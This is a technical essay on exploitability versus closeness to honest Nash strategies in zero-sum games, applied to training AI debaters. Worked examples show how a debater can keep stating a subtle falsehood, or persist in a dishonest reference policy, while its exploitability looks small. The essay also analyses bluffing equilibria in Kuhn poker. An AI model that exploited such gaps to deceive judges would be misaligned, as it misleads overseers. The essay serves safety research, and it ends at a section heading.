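# Low exploitability versus closeness to honest Nash strategies in zero-sum games

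## Exploitability, equilibrium sets and regularized equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or poker between two people, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Researchers who build programs for such games usually grade a strategy by its exploitability, which is roughly how much it gives away to an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. Exploitability measures payoffs rather than behaviour, so a program with low exploitability sometimes plays much like a perfect player but often does not. This matters for AI debate, a proposal to train AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that perfect play will be honest play.

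### Matrix games and Nash strategies

The simplest zero-sum games can be written as a matrix A. In the standard setup, which von Stengel (2022) describes in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, a row player picks a row while a column player picks a column, and the column player then pays the row player the entry where the two meet. The row player wants that entry to be large and the column player wants it small. In matching pennies, the textbook example, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and the row player wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't.

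| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row: tails | −1 | +1 |

Players may randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their rows or columns. The opponent may know the distribution but not the choice drawn from it. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the expected payoff is x'Ay, the average of the entries of A weighted by their probabilities. A best response to y is an x that maximizes x'Ay. Since this payoff is an average over rows, some single row is always a best response.

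A row player who always shows heads loses every round to a column player who has noticed, but one who shows heads and tails with equal probability breaks even against any opponent. Zero is the best guarantee either player can get in this game. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every matrix game, the most the row player can guarantee to win equals the least to which the column player can limit those winnings. This number is the value of the game, v. A Nash strategy is one that guarantees its player the value.

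Under the more familiar definition, a pair of strategies (a profile) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing programs, proves that the two definitions agree in two-player zero-sum games. Half of the proof is that if x guarantees the row player at least v, and y holds the row player to at most v, then the payoff of x against y is exactly v, and neither player can improve on it.

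That argument does not depend on where x and y came from, so any Nash strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the other. Nash strategies are therefore interchangeable, and the players don't need to coordinate. In games with three players or partly overlapping interests, two players who follow different equilibria can both do terribly. The Nash set, which contains all the equilibrium profiles, is also convex, because a blend of two strategies that each guarantee v against every column guarantees v as well. A zero-sum game therefore has either one equilibrium, as matching pennies does, or infinitely many.

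### Exploitability and the duality gap

Suppose the row player shows heads 60 percent of the time. A column player who always shows tails then wins 60 percent of the rounds and loses 40 percent, so the row player's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This is the worst case, since a column player who always shows heads would give the row player +0.2. The exploitability of a row player's strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case expected payoff, here 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. The exploitability of a column player's strategy is the expected payoff of a best-responding row player minus the value of the game. A column player who mixes evenly has exploitability 0.

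The duality gap grades both players at once. It is the best payoff the row player could get against y, minus the worst payoff the column player could inflict on x:

gap(x, y) = max over rows i of (Ay)ᵢ − min over columns j of (x'A)ⱼ

Subtract v from the first term and add it back to the second, and the gap splits into

[max (Ay)ᵢ − v] + [v − min (x'A)ⱼ],

which is the column player's exploitability plus the row player's. In the example it is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when both strategies are Nash strategies.

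A player's exploitability differs from that player's own incentive to switch strategies. When the 60-percent player meets the even mixer, the expected payoff is 0, and the 60-percent player can't gain by switching because every strategy earns 0 against an even mix. The column player, however, could gain 0.2 by switching, because the 60-percent player's strategy is exploitable. The two incentives still add up to the same total as the two exploitabilities, since the current payoff x'Ay cancels.

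The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses "exploitability" for the sum of the two incentives. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* calls that sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players. Many authors instead use the term ε-equilibrium for a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. A profile with a duality gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, and any ε-equilibrium has a duality gap of at most 2ε. Below, "exploitability" refers to a single strategy and "duality gap" to a pair.

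Exploitability is a coarse measure even of skill. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose in the worst case, so they have the same exploitability, although the first is much better at chess.

### Three questions about closeness

We measure the distance between two strategies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This equals the amount of probability one has to move to turn one strategy into the other. The 60-percent player is at distance 0.1 from the even mix. A profile is near an equilibrium if each player's strategy is near that player's equilibrium strategy.

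In matching pennies, exploitability is always exactly twice the distance from the even mix, so it makes no difference which of them one reports. Part of this carries over to every matrix game. Moving an amount d of probability changes the payoff against any given column by at most d times the spread between the largest and smallest entries of the matrix, so a strategy near a Nash strategy has low exploitability. The trouble is in the other direction, where people tend to run together three questions:

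- Is the duality gap small?
- Is the profile near some equilibrium?
- Is the profile near one particular equilibrium that someone has named in advance?

In matching pennies, a strategy can have low exploitability and still be far from Nash if the stakes are small. If the stakes are cut from a penny to a hundredth of a penny, always showing heads has an exploitability of 0.01, while its distance from the only Nash strategy is 0.5, the maximum possible in this game. An exploitability bound of 0.01 would keep the player within half a percentage point of an even mix at the original stakes, but it allows every strategy at the reduced stakes. Rescaling all the payoffs to a standard range would fix this case but not every case, because a game can have high stakes in one part and tiny ones in another.

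Suppose the stakes are restored and the row player can show heads with either hand, with the same payoffs for both. Every strategy that shows tails half the time is a Nash strategy, however it divides the other half between the hands. Suppose also that etiquette requires the right hand. A player who shows tails half the time and uses only the left hand for heads has zero exploitability, but is at distance 0.5 from the equilibrium that follows etiquette. Further training on the payoffs would not correct this, because the payoffs do not depend on which hand is used.

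Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2025), in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games*, call a small gap "weak" approximation and a small distance to the Nash set "strong" approximation. Their games are quantum, with matrices in place of probability distributions and a different norm for distance, but the distinction is the same. They also note that in any fixed game, the distance to the Nash set goes to zero as the gap does, because the gap is continuous and is zero only at equilibria.

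This is consistent with the warning by Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, that an ε-equilibrium need not have an exact equilibrium nearby. In a fixed game, the distance to the Nash set eventually shrinks as the gap shrinks, but the same gap can correspond to any distance when the game varies, as it did when the stakes were cut. The constant in an error bound, an inequality that converts gap into distance, therefore depends on the game. Neither observation shows how close a strategy is to a particular equilibrium when the Nash set is large.

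*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) loosely describes exploitability as measuring "a strategy's distance from the Nash equilibrium". Its formula is a difference of payoffs. The wording doesn't affect the paper's results, but it could mislead a reader who takes it literally, because a strategy with low exploitability need not look like an equilibrium strategy.

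### Penalties toward a reference policy

Training a large model on a game seldom means maximizing the game's payoff alone. Designers often add a penalty for straying from some fixed strategy, the reference policy. The usual measure of straying is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

KL(x‖r) = Σᵢ xᵢ log(xᵢ/rᵢ),

which is zero when x equals r and infinite if x ever plays an action that r never plays. It is not symmetric, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense, but a small KL divergence does imply a small total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). For the 60-percent player and an even mix, the KL divergence is about 0.020 and the resulting bound about 0.1003, just above the true distance of 0.1.

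Give the row player a reference policy r and the column player a reference policy s. In the KL-regularized game the row player maximizes, and the column player minimizes,

x'Ay − τ KL(x‖r) + τ KL(y‖s).

The number τ is the regularization strength, and larger values keep both players closer to their reference policies. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best response in closed form, writing 1/η for τ. The row player plays row i with probability proportional to rᵢ · exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ), which shifts the reference policy r toward rows with higher payoffs. A row with very low probability under r stays rare unless its payoff advantage is large compared with τ.

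The KL-regularized equilibrium is the profile in which both players respond to each other in this way. It is unique, even if the original game had infinitely many equilibria. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) attributes this to a property called strong monotonicity. If we add up how each player's incentives change between two candidate equilibria, the payoff terms cancel because the game is zero-sum, and the curvature of the penalty leaves a positive remainder unless the two candidates are the same profile.

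In the matching pennies example, suppose the row player's reference policy shows heads 80 percent of the time, the column player's is an even mix, and τ = 1. At the regularized equilibrium, the row player shows heads about 67 percent of the time and the column player about 33 percent. Each strategy is a best response to the other when the penalties are included, but in the original game the pair has a duality gap of about 0.68, which is large when payoffs run from −1 to 1. With τ = 0.1, the frequencies are about 50.3 and 46.6 percent, and the gap is about 0.08. The gap goes to zero as τ does. For uniform reference policies, *The Harder Path* (2026) bounds it by τ times the sum of the logarithms of the two players' numbers of actions.

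A penalty can be useful even though it shifts the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's judgements of their outputs, the penalty keeps the tuned model from drifting too far from the pre-trained one, into regions where reward estimates rest on little data and tend to be too optimistic. A penalty can also help learning converge, since naive learning in zero-sum games can cycle. Kubicek and colleagues note that the policy-gradient methods behind the strongest programs for the board game Stratego use KL penalties for this purpose, then weaken the penalty or slowly move the reference policy to approach an equilibrium of the original game.

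Kubicek and colleagues also prove that, with a KL penalty, the two players' divergences from their reference policies at the regularized equilibrium sum to at most the duality gap of the reference policies divided by τ. If the reference policies are already Nash strategies, the regularized equilibrium is exactly the reference profile. The penalty can therefore single out one equilibrium from a large Nash set, which payoffs alone cannot do, but someone must first supply a good reference policy.

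### Debate, and where honesty comes in

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each system is trained to maximize its probability of winning, which makes the game zero-sum. Recent experiments use variations of this structure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges. If a fraction r of the judge's votes go to the solver, the solver's basic reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. These rewards sum to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria.

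The proposal rests on the conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in all Nash equilibria of the game both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Being near any equilibrium would then be as good as being near an honest one. But if only some equilibria are honest, a debater could play an equilibrium strategy without being honest, just as a player could show the coin with the left hand instead of the right.

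Exploitability depends only on payoffs, which in debate are the verdicts, so swapping the labels "honest" and "dishonest" on the rows of the payoff matrix leaves every exploitability the same. Honesty depends on whether statements are true, whether the debater believes them, and whether they mislead. An honest Nash strategy is therefore a Nash strategy that also meets some standard of honesty, which the designers have to state separately. In the debates of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, each debater must defend one of two opposing statements, may not concede, and is told that winning is the primary objective. A debater assigned the false statement can play this game extremely well by making that statement persuasive.

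Developers who train debaters can at best hope to show that the duality gap is small, but they would like to conclude that the debaters are close to honest Nash strategies. The question is when that conclusion follows, and what developers can still conclude from a small gap if it doesn't.

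## A game in which a subtle falsehood costs almost nothing

A game with a single decision can show that a small duality gap does not guarantee honest play. The row player is a debater who chooses between an honest statement, a subtle falsehood and a blatant lie. The debater's payoff is 0 for the honest statement, −δ for the subtle falsehood and −1 for the blatant lie, where δ is a small positive number, here 0.01. The column player is the opposing debater, whose moves do not affect these payoffs. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the debater has a 50% chance of winning with the honest statement, 49.5% with the subtle falsehood and 0% with the blatant lie.

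| Statement | Payoff | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 50% |
| Subtle falsehood | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| Blatant lie | −1 | 0% |

The value of this game is 0, and the debater can guarantee it only by making the honest statement every time. So there is exactly one Nash strategy for the debater, and it is honest. A debater who makes the subtle falsehood with probability x_S and the blatant lie with probability x_B has

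exploitability = 0.01·x_S + x_B,

distance from honesty = x_S + x_B.

Always stating the subtle falsehood therefore has an exploitability of 0.01, and its distance from the honest strategy is 1, the maximum. A debater who is honest 99 percent of the time and tells the blatant lie otherwise has the same exploitability, but a distance of only 0.01. Exploitability alone can't distinguish these two debaters. In this game, the debater's exploitability is also the duality gap of the whole profile, because the opponent can't play suboptimally.

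In this game, a strategy's distance from the honest Nash strategy can be up to 1/δ = 100 times its exploitability. In other games, the smallest payoff loss from a dishonest action plays a similar role to δ. The uniqueness of the honest Nash strategy doesn't prevent this gap, because it only determines which strategy is played when exploitability is exactly zero.

### What a penalty does to the debater's choice

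Now give the debater a reference policy r and a regularization strength τ. The debater's best response has the closed form from before. If uᵢ is the payoff of statement i, then

xᵢ = rᵢ · exp(uᵢ/τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In most games the payoffs uᵢ depend on the opponent's strategy, and one has to solve for both players at once. Here they don't, so this formula is already the regularized equilibrium.

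The formula also limits how exploitable the debater can be. Take logarithms and rearrange, and every statement satisfies

uᵢ = τ log(xᵢ/rᵢ) + τ log Z.

Averaging both sides over the debater's own strategy x gives its expected payoff, τ KL(x‖r) + τ log Z. Now subtract that from the same equation for the best response, b. The term with Z cancels, leaving

u_b − Σ xᵢuᵢ = τ log(x_b/r_b) − τ KL(x‖r) ≤ τ log(1/r_b).

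The inequality holds because x_b is at most 1 and a KL divergence is never negative. The left side is what the debater could gain by switching to its best response, which in this game equals its exploitability. So exploitability is at most τ times the logarithm of 1/r_b, where r_b is the probability of the best response under the reference policy. If several statements are equally good, r_b can be their combined probability. This matters for text because any single wording of an honest answer may be extremely improbable.

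In games where the opponent has influence, the inequality limits only a player's own incentive to switch, so bounding the duality gap requires adding the two players' terms. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2023) proves a version for games with several moves. It defines exploitability as half the duality gap. If the reference policy gives every action a probability of at least p and the game lasts T steps, exploitability at the regularized equilibrium is at most τT log(1/p). The guarantee therefore weakens as the game gets longer, unless τ shrinks to compensate.

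With a uniform reference policy, which gives each statement a probability of one third, the three-statement game works out as follows.

| τ | Honest | Subtle falsehood | Blatant lie | Exploitability | Bound, τ log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.00002 | 0.0048 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | about 0 | 0.0027 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0011 |

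Between τ = 1 and τ = 0.1, exploitability falls by a factor of more than 30, but the debater states the subtle falsehood more often, going from 42 percent of the time to 47.5 percent. Nearly all of the improvement in exploitability comes from the blatant lie, which almost disappears. About two thirds of its probability goes to the honest statement and one third to the subtle falsehood. Someone tracking exploitability during training would see excellent progress even as the subtle falsehood became more common.

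Exploitability falls by less than half between τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. By τ = 0.001 the debater is almost perfectly honest, but its exploitability was already below half a percentage point when it was wrong about half the time.

### Why τ must fall well below δ

For any two statements, the payoff difference fixes the ratio of their probabilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which is about recovering players' payoffs from the way they play, writes the equilibrium condition in this form for uniform reference policies: the difference in payoff between two actions equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the honest statement and the subtle falsehood, this means

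x_S / x_H = exp(−δ/τ).

Only the size of δ relative to τ matters. When τ is ten times δ, the ratio is 0.90, and the debater treats the two statements as nearly equivalent. When τ equals δ, the ratio is 0.37. Getting the subtle falsehood below 1 percent requires δ/τ above about 4.6, so τ must be below about 0.0022.

This is less surprising if we think of τ as the scale of random noise in a player's payoffs. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) explains that the equilibrium with uniform reference policies has an older name, the quantal response equilibrium, and was originally a model of players whose payoffs contain such noise. A player whose payoffs contain noise of size 0.1 will reliably avoid a loss of 1 but will hardly notice a loss of 0.01.

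It also explains why exploitability stays low throughout. Leaving the blatant lie aside, the subtle falsehood contributes δ/(1 + exp(δ/τ)) to exploitability. This is small when δ is much smaller than τ, because each falsehood barely lowers the debater's payoff even though it is frequent, and when δ is much larger than τ, because the debater rarely states the falsehood. For a given τ, the contribution never exceeds about 0.28τ. A regularized debater therefore makes most of its mistakes where they reduce its payoff only slightly, and exploitability is worst at detecting those mistakes.

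Cen and colleagues give a recipe for choosing τ. To obtain a duality gap of at most ε in the original game, set τ to ε/4 divided by the sum of the logarithms of the two players' numbers of actions, and run their algorithm until it is close enough to the regularized equilibrium. The recipe works even if the game has many Nash equilibria. But it only limits a difference in payoffs, which can be small even when the debater often states a falsehood. Suppose a developer would be satisfied with a gap of 0.05 in the three-statement game, and treat the opponent as having a single move. The recipe gives τ ≈ 0.011, and at the regularized equilibrium the debater states the subtle falsehood 29 percent of the time. The gap in the original game is 0.003, well below the target. To get honest play from this recipe, the developer would have to choose ε with δ in mind, and so would need to know roughly how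 little payoff the debater loses by stating the least-penalized falsehood.

Lowering τ also slows convergence. In the analysis by Cen and colleagues, the number of iterations needed to approach the regularized equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ when τ is small, so going from 0.1 to 0.001 takes nearly a hundred times as many. Their algorithms also receive exact payoffs, whereas a debater usually learns from individual verdicts. With win rates of 50 and 49.5 percent, it would take around 80,000 debates with each statement for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

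*The Harder Path* studies this sort of difficulty using pairs of two-by-two games whose payoffs differ by a small amount proportional to ε, but which have different Nash strategies for one player. Even under ideal conditions, that player needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to tell which game it is in. If both players must also converge to equilibrium while they learn, this rises to the order of 1/ε⁴, because an opponent close to its Nash strategy makes the learner's two actions almost equally good. Such small payoff differences are hard to learn from and barely affect the exploitability of the result.

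### Which gap, and close in what sense

Papers on regularized games use "duality gap" for two different quantities. One is the gap of the original game. The other is the gap of the game with the penalties included, which is zero at the regularized equilibrium for any τ and reference policy. Chen and colleagues use the gap with penalties when they prove that their method learns quickly from a fixed dataset, which is sensible if the goal is to find the regularized equilibrium. In the three-statement game, however, a debater at the regularized equilibrium for τ = 0.1 states the subtle falsehood 47.5 percent of the time, though its gap is zero with the penalties and 0.0048 without them.

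Sokota and colleagues show the difference experimentally in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double if either player chooses scissors. With a fixed amount of regularization, their method drove the regularized exploitability to zero, but exploitability in the original game levelled off above zero. When they gradually reduced the regularization, exploitability in the original game also went to zero.

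Claims of closeness should also specify how closeness is measured. In a proof, *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) describes the regularized solution as close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game "in terms of duality gap", with an error proportional to τ. This is correct, and the qualification matters because the profile with τ = 0.1 in the three-statement game is very near equilibrium in duality gap but nearly half the maximum distance away in total variation.

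### When the judge scores two statements alike

Suppose the judge can't tell the subtle falsehood from the honest statement and gives them the same score, so that δ = 0. The debater's payoff is then −x_B, since only the blatant lie lowers it. Every mixture of the honest statement and the subtle falsehood therefore guarantees the game's value of 0 and is a Nash strategy, including the one that always states the falsehood. The payoffs give no reason to prefer the honest statement, just as they gave no reason to prefer the right hand in matching pennies.

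Small changes in δ can change the set of Nash strategies abruptly while barely changing exploitability. Honesty is the only Nash strategy for any positive δ, but there are infinitely many Nash strategies at δ = 0. If the judge is slightly biased the other way and scores the subtle falsehood +0.01, always stating it becomes the only Nash strategy, and honesty has an exploitability of 0.01. A shift of 0.02 in the score of one statement therefore moves the unique equilibrium from complete honesty to complete dishonesty, so I would hesitate to call either equilibrium robust.

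With δ = 0, the penalty determines the split between the two statements. Their payoffs cancel from the formula and leave x_S/x_H = r_S/r_H, so the debater keeps the reference policy's ratio at every value of τ, even though lowering τ removes the blatant lie faster. A uniform reference policy gives an even split. Multiple equilibria can also arise without interchangeable statements, as in Kuhn poker, a very small card game with many equilibria and no duplicate actions.

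### Changing the reference policy

We now return δ to 0.01, keep τ at 0.1, and replace the uniform reference policy with each of two alternatives. The first is mostly honest, with probabilities of 0.90 for the honest statement, 0.09 for the subtle falsehood and 0.01 for the blatant lie. The second is mostly dishonest, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01 for the same three statements.

| | Mostly honest reference | Mostly dishonest reference |
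|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsehood, reference policy | 9% | 89% |
| Subtle falsehood, regularized equilibrium | 8% | 89% |
| Exploitability, reference policy | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| Exploitability, regularized equilibrium | 0.0008 | 0.009 |
| Distance between the two strategies | 0.017 | 0.010 |

In both cases, the probability of the blatant lie falls from 1 percent to less than one in a million, and exploitability drops accordingly. The probability of the subtle falsehood hardly changes. The mostly dishonest debater halves its exploitability but remains practically as dishonest as before.

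Lowering τ can still overcome the dishonest reference policy, but τ must be lower than in the uniform case because the falsehood starts with an advantage of 8.9 to 1. Reducing the falsehood's probability below 1 percent now takes a τ of about 0.0015. The developer can instead keep τ at 0.1 and repeatedly replace the reference policy with the latest equilibrium. Each round multiplies the ratio of falsehood to honesty by exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, so it takes 68 rounds to get below 1 percent. If δ were 0, repeating this would never reduce the ratio.

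### Why a good reference policy survives, honest or not

This persistence is an instance of a general result. Let the reference profile (r, s) have a duality gap of ε in the original game, and let (x, y) be the regularized equilibrium. Then

KL(x‖r) + KL(r‖x) + KL(y‖s) + KL(s‖y) ≤ ε/τ.

The proof needs only the closed form of the best response. For the row player, it gives τ log(xᵢ/rᵢ) = (Ay)ᵢ − τ log Z. Multiply both sides by xᵢ − rᵢ and sum over the rows. The constant drops out because x and r both sum to one, and the left side becomes the two divergences between x and r:

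τ [KL(x‖r) + KL(r‖x)] = x'Ay − r'Ay.

The same steps for the column player, who wants the payoff to be small, give

τ [KL(y‖s) + KL(s‖y)] = x'As − x'Ay.

Add the two equations. The payoff x'Ay cancels, and the right side is x'As − r'Ay. But x'As is at most the best payoff any row could get against s, and r'Ay is at least the worst payoff any column could inflict on r. Their difference is therefore at most the duality gap of (r, s), which is ε. Dividing by τ finishes the proof. (An action with zero reference probability keeps zero probability, so it drops out of the sums.)

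If the reference profile is an exact equilibrium, ε is zero and neither strategy moves, whatever τ is. Otherwise, the inequality implies that neither player's strategy moves by more than half the square root of ε/τ in total variation. For the mostly dishonest reference policy, this bound is 0.22 while the actual distance is 0.010, so the bound can be quite loose.

The proof doesn't assume that the reference policy is honest, so it gives the same guarantee for a dishonest policy with a small duality gap as for an honest one with the same gap. In the table above, the mostly dishonest policy moved less. When δ = 0, a reference policy that always states the subtle falsehood is an exact Nash strategy, and penalized training reproduces it perfectly.

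This result is consistent with the earlier condition on τ. A debater that never tells the blatant lie has a gap of at most δ, however often it states the subtle falsehood. If τ is much larger than δ, then ε/τ is small and the debater must stay close to where it started. The inequality allows a large change only when τ is around δ or smaller.

The bound by Kubicek and colleagues mentioned earlier is one half of this inequality. It covers only the divergences from the regularized equilibrium to the reference policies, which they call magnets, although their appendix proves both directions before dropping one. Their theorem is more general in one respect, because it allows Bregman divergences besides KL as penalties. They apply it to strategies that assign probabilities to whole plans or sequences of moves, and it does not directly cover policies that set probabilities separately at each decision,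 as neural network policies usually do.

They use the theorem for a different purpose. A game-playing program often has a decent strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and spends extra computation during play to improve it for the current situation. This can make the strategy worse if the program assumes too much about its opponent. With the blueprint as a fixed magnet, the theorem limits how far the strategy can move from it. A second theorem limits the new strategy's exploitability to ε plus the largest payoff times the square root of 4ε/τ. For the mostly dishonest debater, this second bound is 0.89, about a hundred times its actual exploitability.

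The experiments on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors started from blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02. When the magnet stayed fixed, the strategy stayed near equilibrium. When the magnet moved with the strategy, the program drifted toward a best response to the opponent it had assumed, which a different opponent could exploit. Staying near a strong blueprint protects a program that only aims to win, but it helps a debater only as far as the blueprint is honest, and someone has to check that by means other than exploitability.

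### A game in which the two measures agree

The opponent in the three-statement game can do nothing about a falsehood, which may make the example seem unfair. In a simple checking game, the debater either makes an honest statement or lies, and the opponent can counter lies by choosing to check.

| | Opponent checks | Opponent does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Debater lies | −1 | +1 |

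The debater can guarantee itself 0 by being honest, and an opponent who always checks can hold it to 0, so the value of the game is 0. A debater that lies with probability q does worst against an opponent who always checks, and its expected payoff is then −q. Its exploitability is therefore q, which is also its distance from the honest strategy. For example, a debater with an exploitability of 0.01 lies 1 percent of the time.

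With uniform reference policies and τ = 0.1, the debater lies with probability 0.035 in the regularized equilibrium, and the opponent checks about two thirds of the time. The debater's exploitability is also 0.035. The opponent's is zero, because any checking rate of at least one half is a Nash strategy. With τ = 0.01, the debater lies with probability of about 0.0007, whereas in the three-statement game the debater still told the subtle falsehood with probability 0.27 at the same τ.

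The agreement depends on exploitability being a worst-case measure. Against an opponent who checks exactly half the time, the debater loses nothing by lying, just as the 60-percent player lost nothing to the even mixer in matching pennies. Sokota and colleagues note that a player who is sure of facing such an opponent can "slack off". Lying still raises the debater's exploitability, because exploitability is measured against the opponent who would punish lying the most.

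However, a lie raises exploitability only by as much as the judge would deduct for it. If the payoff of a lie that the opponent checks is changed from −1 to −0.01 and everything else stays the same, honesty is still the debater's only Nash strategy. But a debater who lies with probability q now has an exploitability of 0.01q, so always lying has an exploitability of 0.01, the same as the subtle falsehood. With uniform reference policies and τ = 0.1, the opponent checks more than 99 percent of the time, and the debater lies 49 percent of the time with an exploitability of 0.005.

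## Kuhn poker: equilibria that bluff and equilibria that do not

The first player in Kuhn poker has infinitely many Nash strategies, even though no two moves in the game are interchangeable. One of these strategies never bluffs, and another bluffs a third of the time with the worst card.

### The rules and the Nash strategies

Harold Kuhn published the game in 1950 as a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player then either bets another chip or checks (passes).

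- After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the higher card wins two chips from the other player.
- After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins one chip. If the second player bets instead, the first player must fold or call, with the same consequences as above.

Nobody should call with a 1, which always loses, or fold a 3, which always wins. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* points out that the second player also gains nothing by betting a 2 after a check, because the first player will fold a 1 and call with a 3. The first player does at least as well by checking a 2, and perhaps calling a later bet, as by betting it.

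Kuhn found all the Nash strategies for the remaining decisions. The second player has only one, which bluffs with a 1 after a check a third of the time and calls a bet with a 2 a third of the time. The first player has a family of strategies, which *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (Ganzfried, 2021) describes with a number α that can take any value from 0 to 1.

| First player's decision | Probability | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
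|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet a 1 (bluff) | α/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Bet a 3 | α | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Call with a 2 after checking | 1/3 + α/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The value of the game is −1/18, so with perfect play on both sides the first player loses one chip every 18 hands on average.

### Why every α has zero exploitability

Suppose the second player holds a 2 and the first player bets. The first player must have a 1 or a 3, and bets a 3 three times as often as a 1, so the second player is behind three times out of four. Calling therefore earns

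¼ · 2 − ¾ · 2 = −1,

which is exactly what folding earns. The second player can't profit by calling more or less often, and α has dropped out of the calculation.

The second player's other real decision is whether to bluff with a 1 after a check. Checking loses one chip for certain. A bluff against a 2 wins one chip if the first player folds and loses two otherwise, which averages −α. A bluff against a 3 always loses two. The first player always checks a 2 but checks a 3 only with probability 1 − α, so the bluff earns

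[−α − 2(1 − α)] / (2 − α) = −1,

again the same as not bluffing.

The second player is therefore playing a best response if they never bluff, never call with a 2, bet a 3 after a check, and call any bet with a 3. Against this opponent, the first player's expected payoff for each deal is as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 + 2α/3 |
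| 1 | 3 | −1 − α/3 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | −4/3 − α/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely, and the terms in α cancel, leaving an average of −1/18. This is the first player's worst case for every α, and it equals the value of the game, so every α has zero exploitability.

The strategies at the two ends of the family nevertheless look very different. The first player always checks a 3 when α = 0 and always bets it when α = 1. As probability distributions over complete plans for the game, the two strategies have no plan in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum.

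### Which of these strategies is honest?

The α = 0 strategy never bluffs, but it isn't fully honest, because it checks every 3 to hide the best card in the hope that the second player will bet. Kuhn calls this underbidding, and poker players call it slow-playing. Ganzfried counts both bluffing and slow-playing a 3 as "deceptive behavior". At α = 1 the first player never slow-plays a 3 but bluffs with a third of the 1s. For values of α in between, the first player sometimes bluffs and sometimes slow-plays.

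Suppose the first player opens with a bet when holding a 3 and at no other time. No Nash strategy does this. The second player could safely fold every 2 to a bet. A check would also reveal that the first player has no 3, which makes bluffing with a 1 more attractive. To deter the bluff, the first player has to call with a 2 two thirds of the time, instead of one third as at α = 0. When the first player has a 2 and the second has a 3, the additional calls lose another third of a chip on average. The other five deals pay the same as at α = 0, so the exploitability of this strategy is one sixth of a third, or 1/18, and no other calling rate lowers it.

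The number of honest Nash strategies therefore depends on how honesty is defined. If it means never betting a weak card as though it were strong, the first player has exactly one, at α = 0. If it means never hiding a strong card, the first player also has exactly one, at α = 1. If it means both, there are none. One could also argue that a bluff is not a lie, because everyone at the table knows that players bluff. Every α would then be honest. Similarly, whether a debater who never states a falsehood but withholds a decisive fact is honest depends on the definition.

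Under the definition that forbids bluffing, the second player has no honest Nash strategy, because that player's only Nash strategy requires bluffing a third of the time. Every equilibrium of Kuhn poker therefore involves some bluffing, even when the first player never bluffs.

Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes and found that the first player's family of Nash strategies exists only when the bet equals the initial stake. If the bet is smaller, the first player has a single Nash strategy, which is to always bet a 3 and to bluff with probability b/(2a + b), where a is the stake and b the bet. If the bet is between one and two times the stake, the only Nash strategy is to never bluff and always check a 3. With a stake of one chip, a first player following the Nash strategy bluffs with 33 percent of the 1s when the bet is 0.99 chips and never bluffs when it is 1.01.

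Exploitability hardly changes over the same range. Ganzfried proves that if every payoff in two games agrees to within ε, a Nash strategy for one is exploitable by at most 2ε in the other. Changing the bet by 0.01 changes each payoff by at most 0.01, so every strategy in the original family is exploitable by at most 0.02 in both altered games.

### Which equilibrium an algorithm finds

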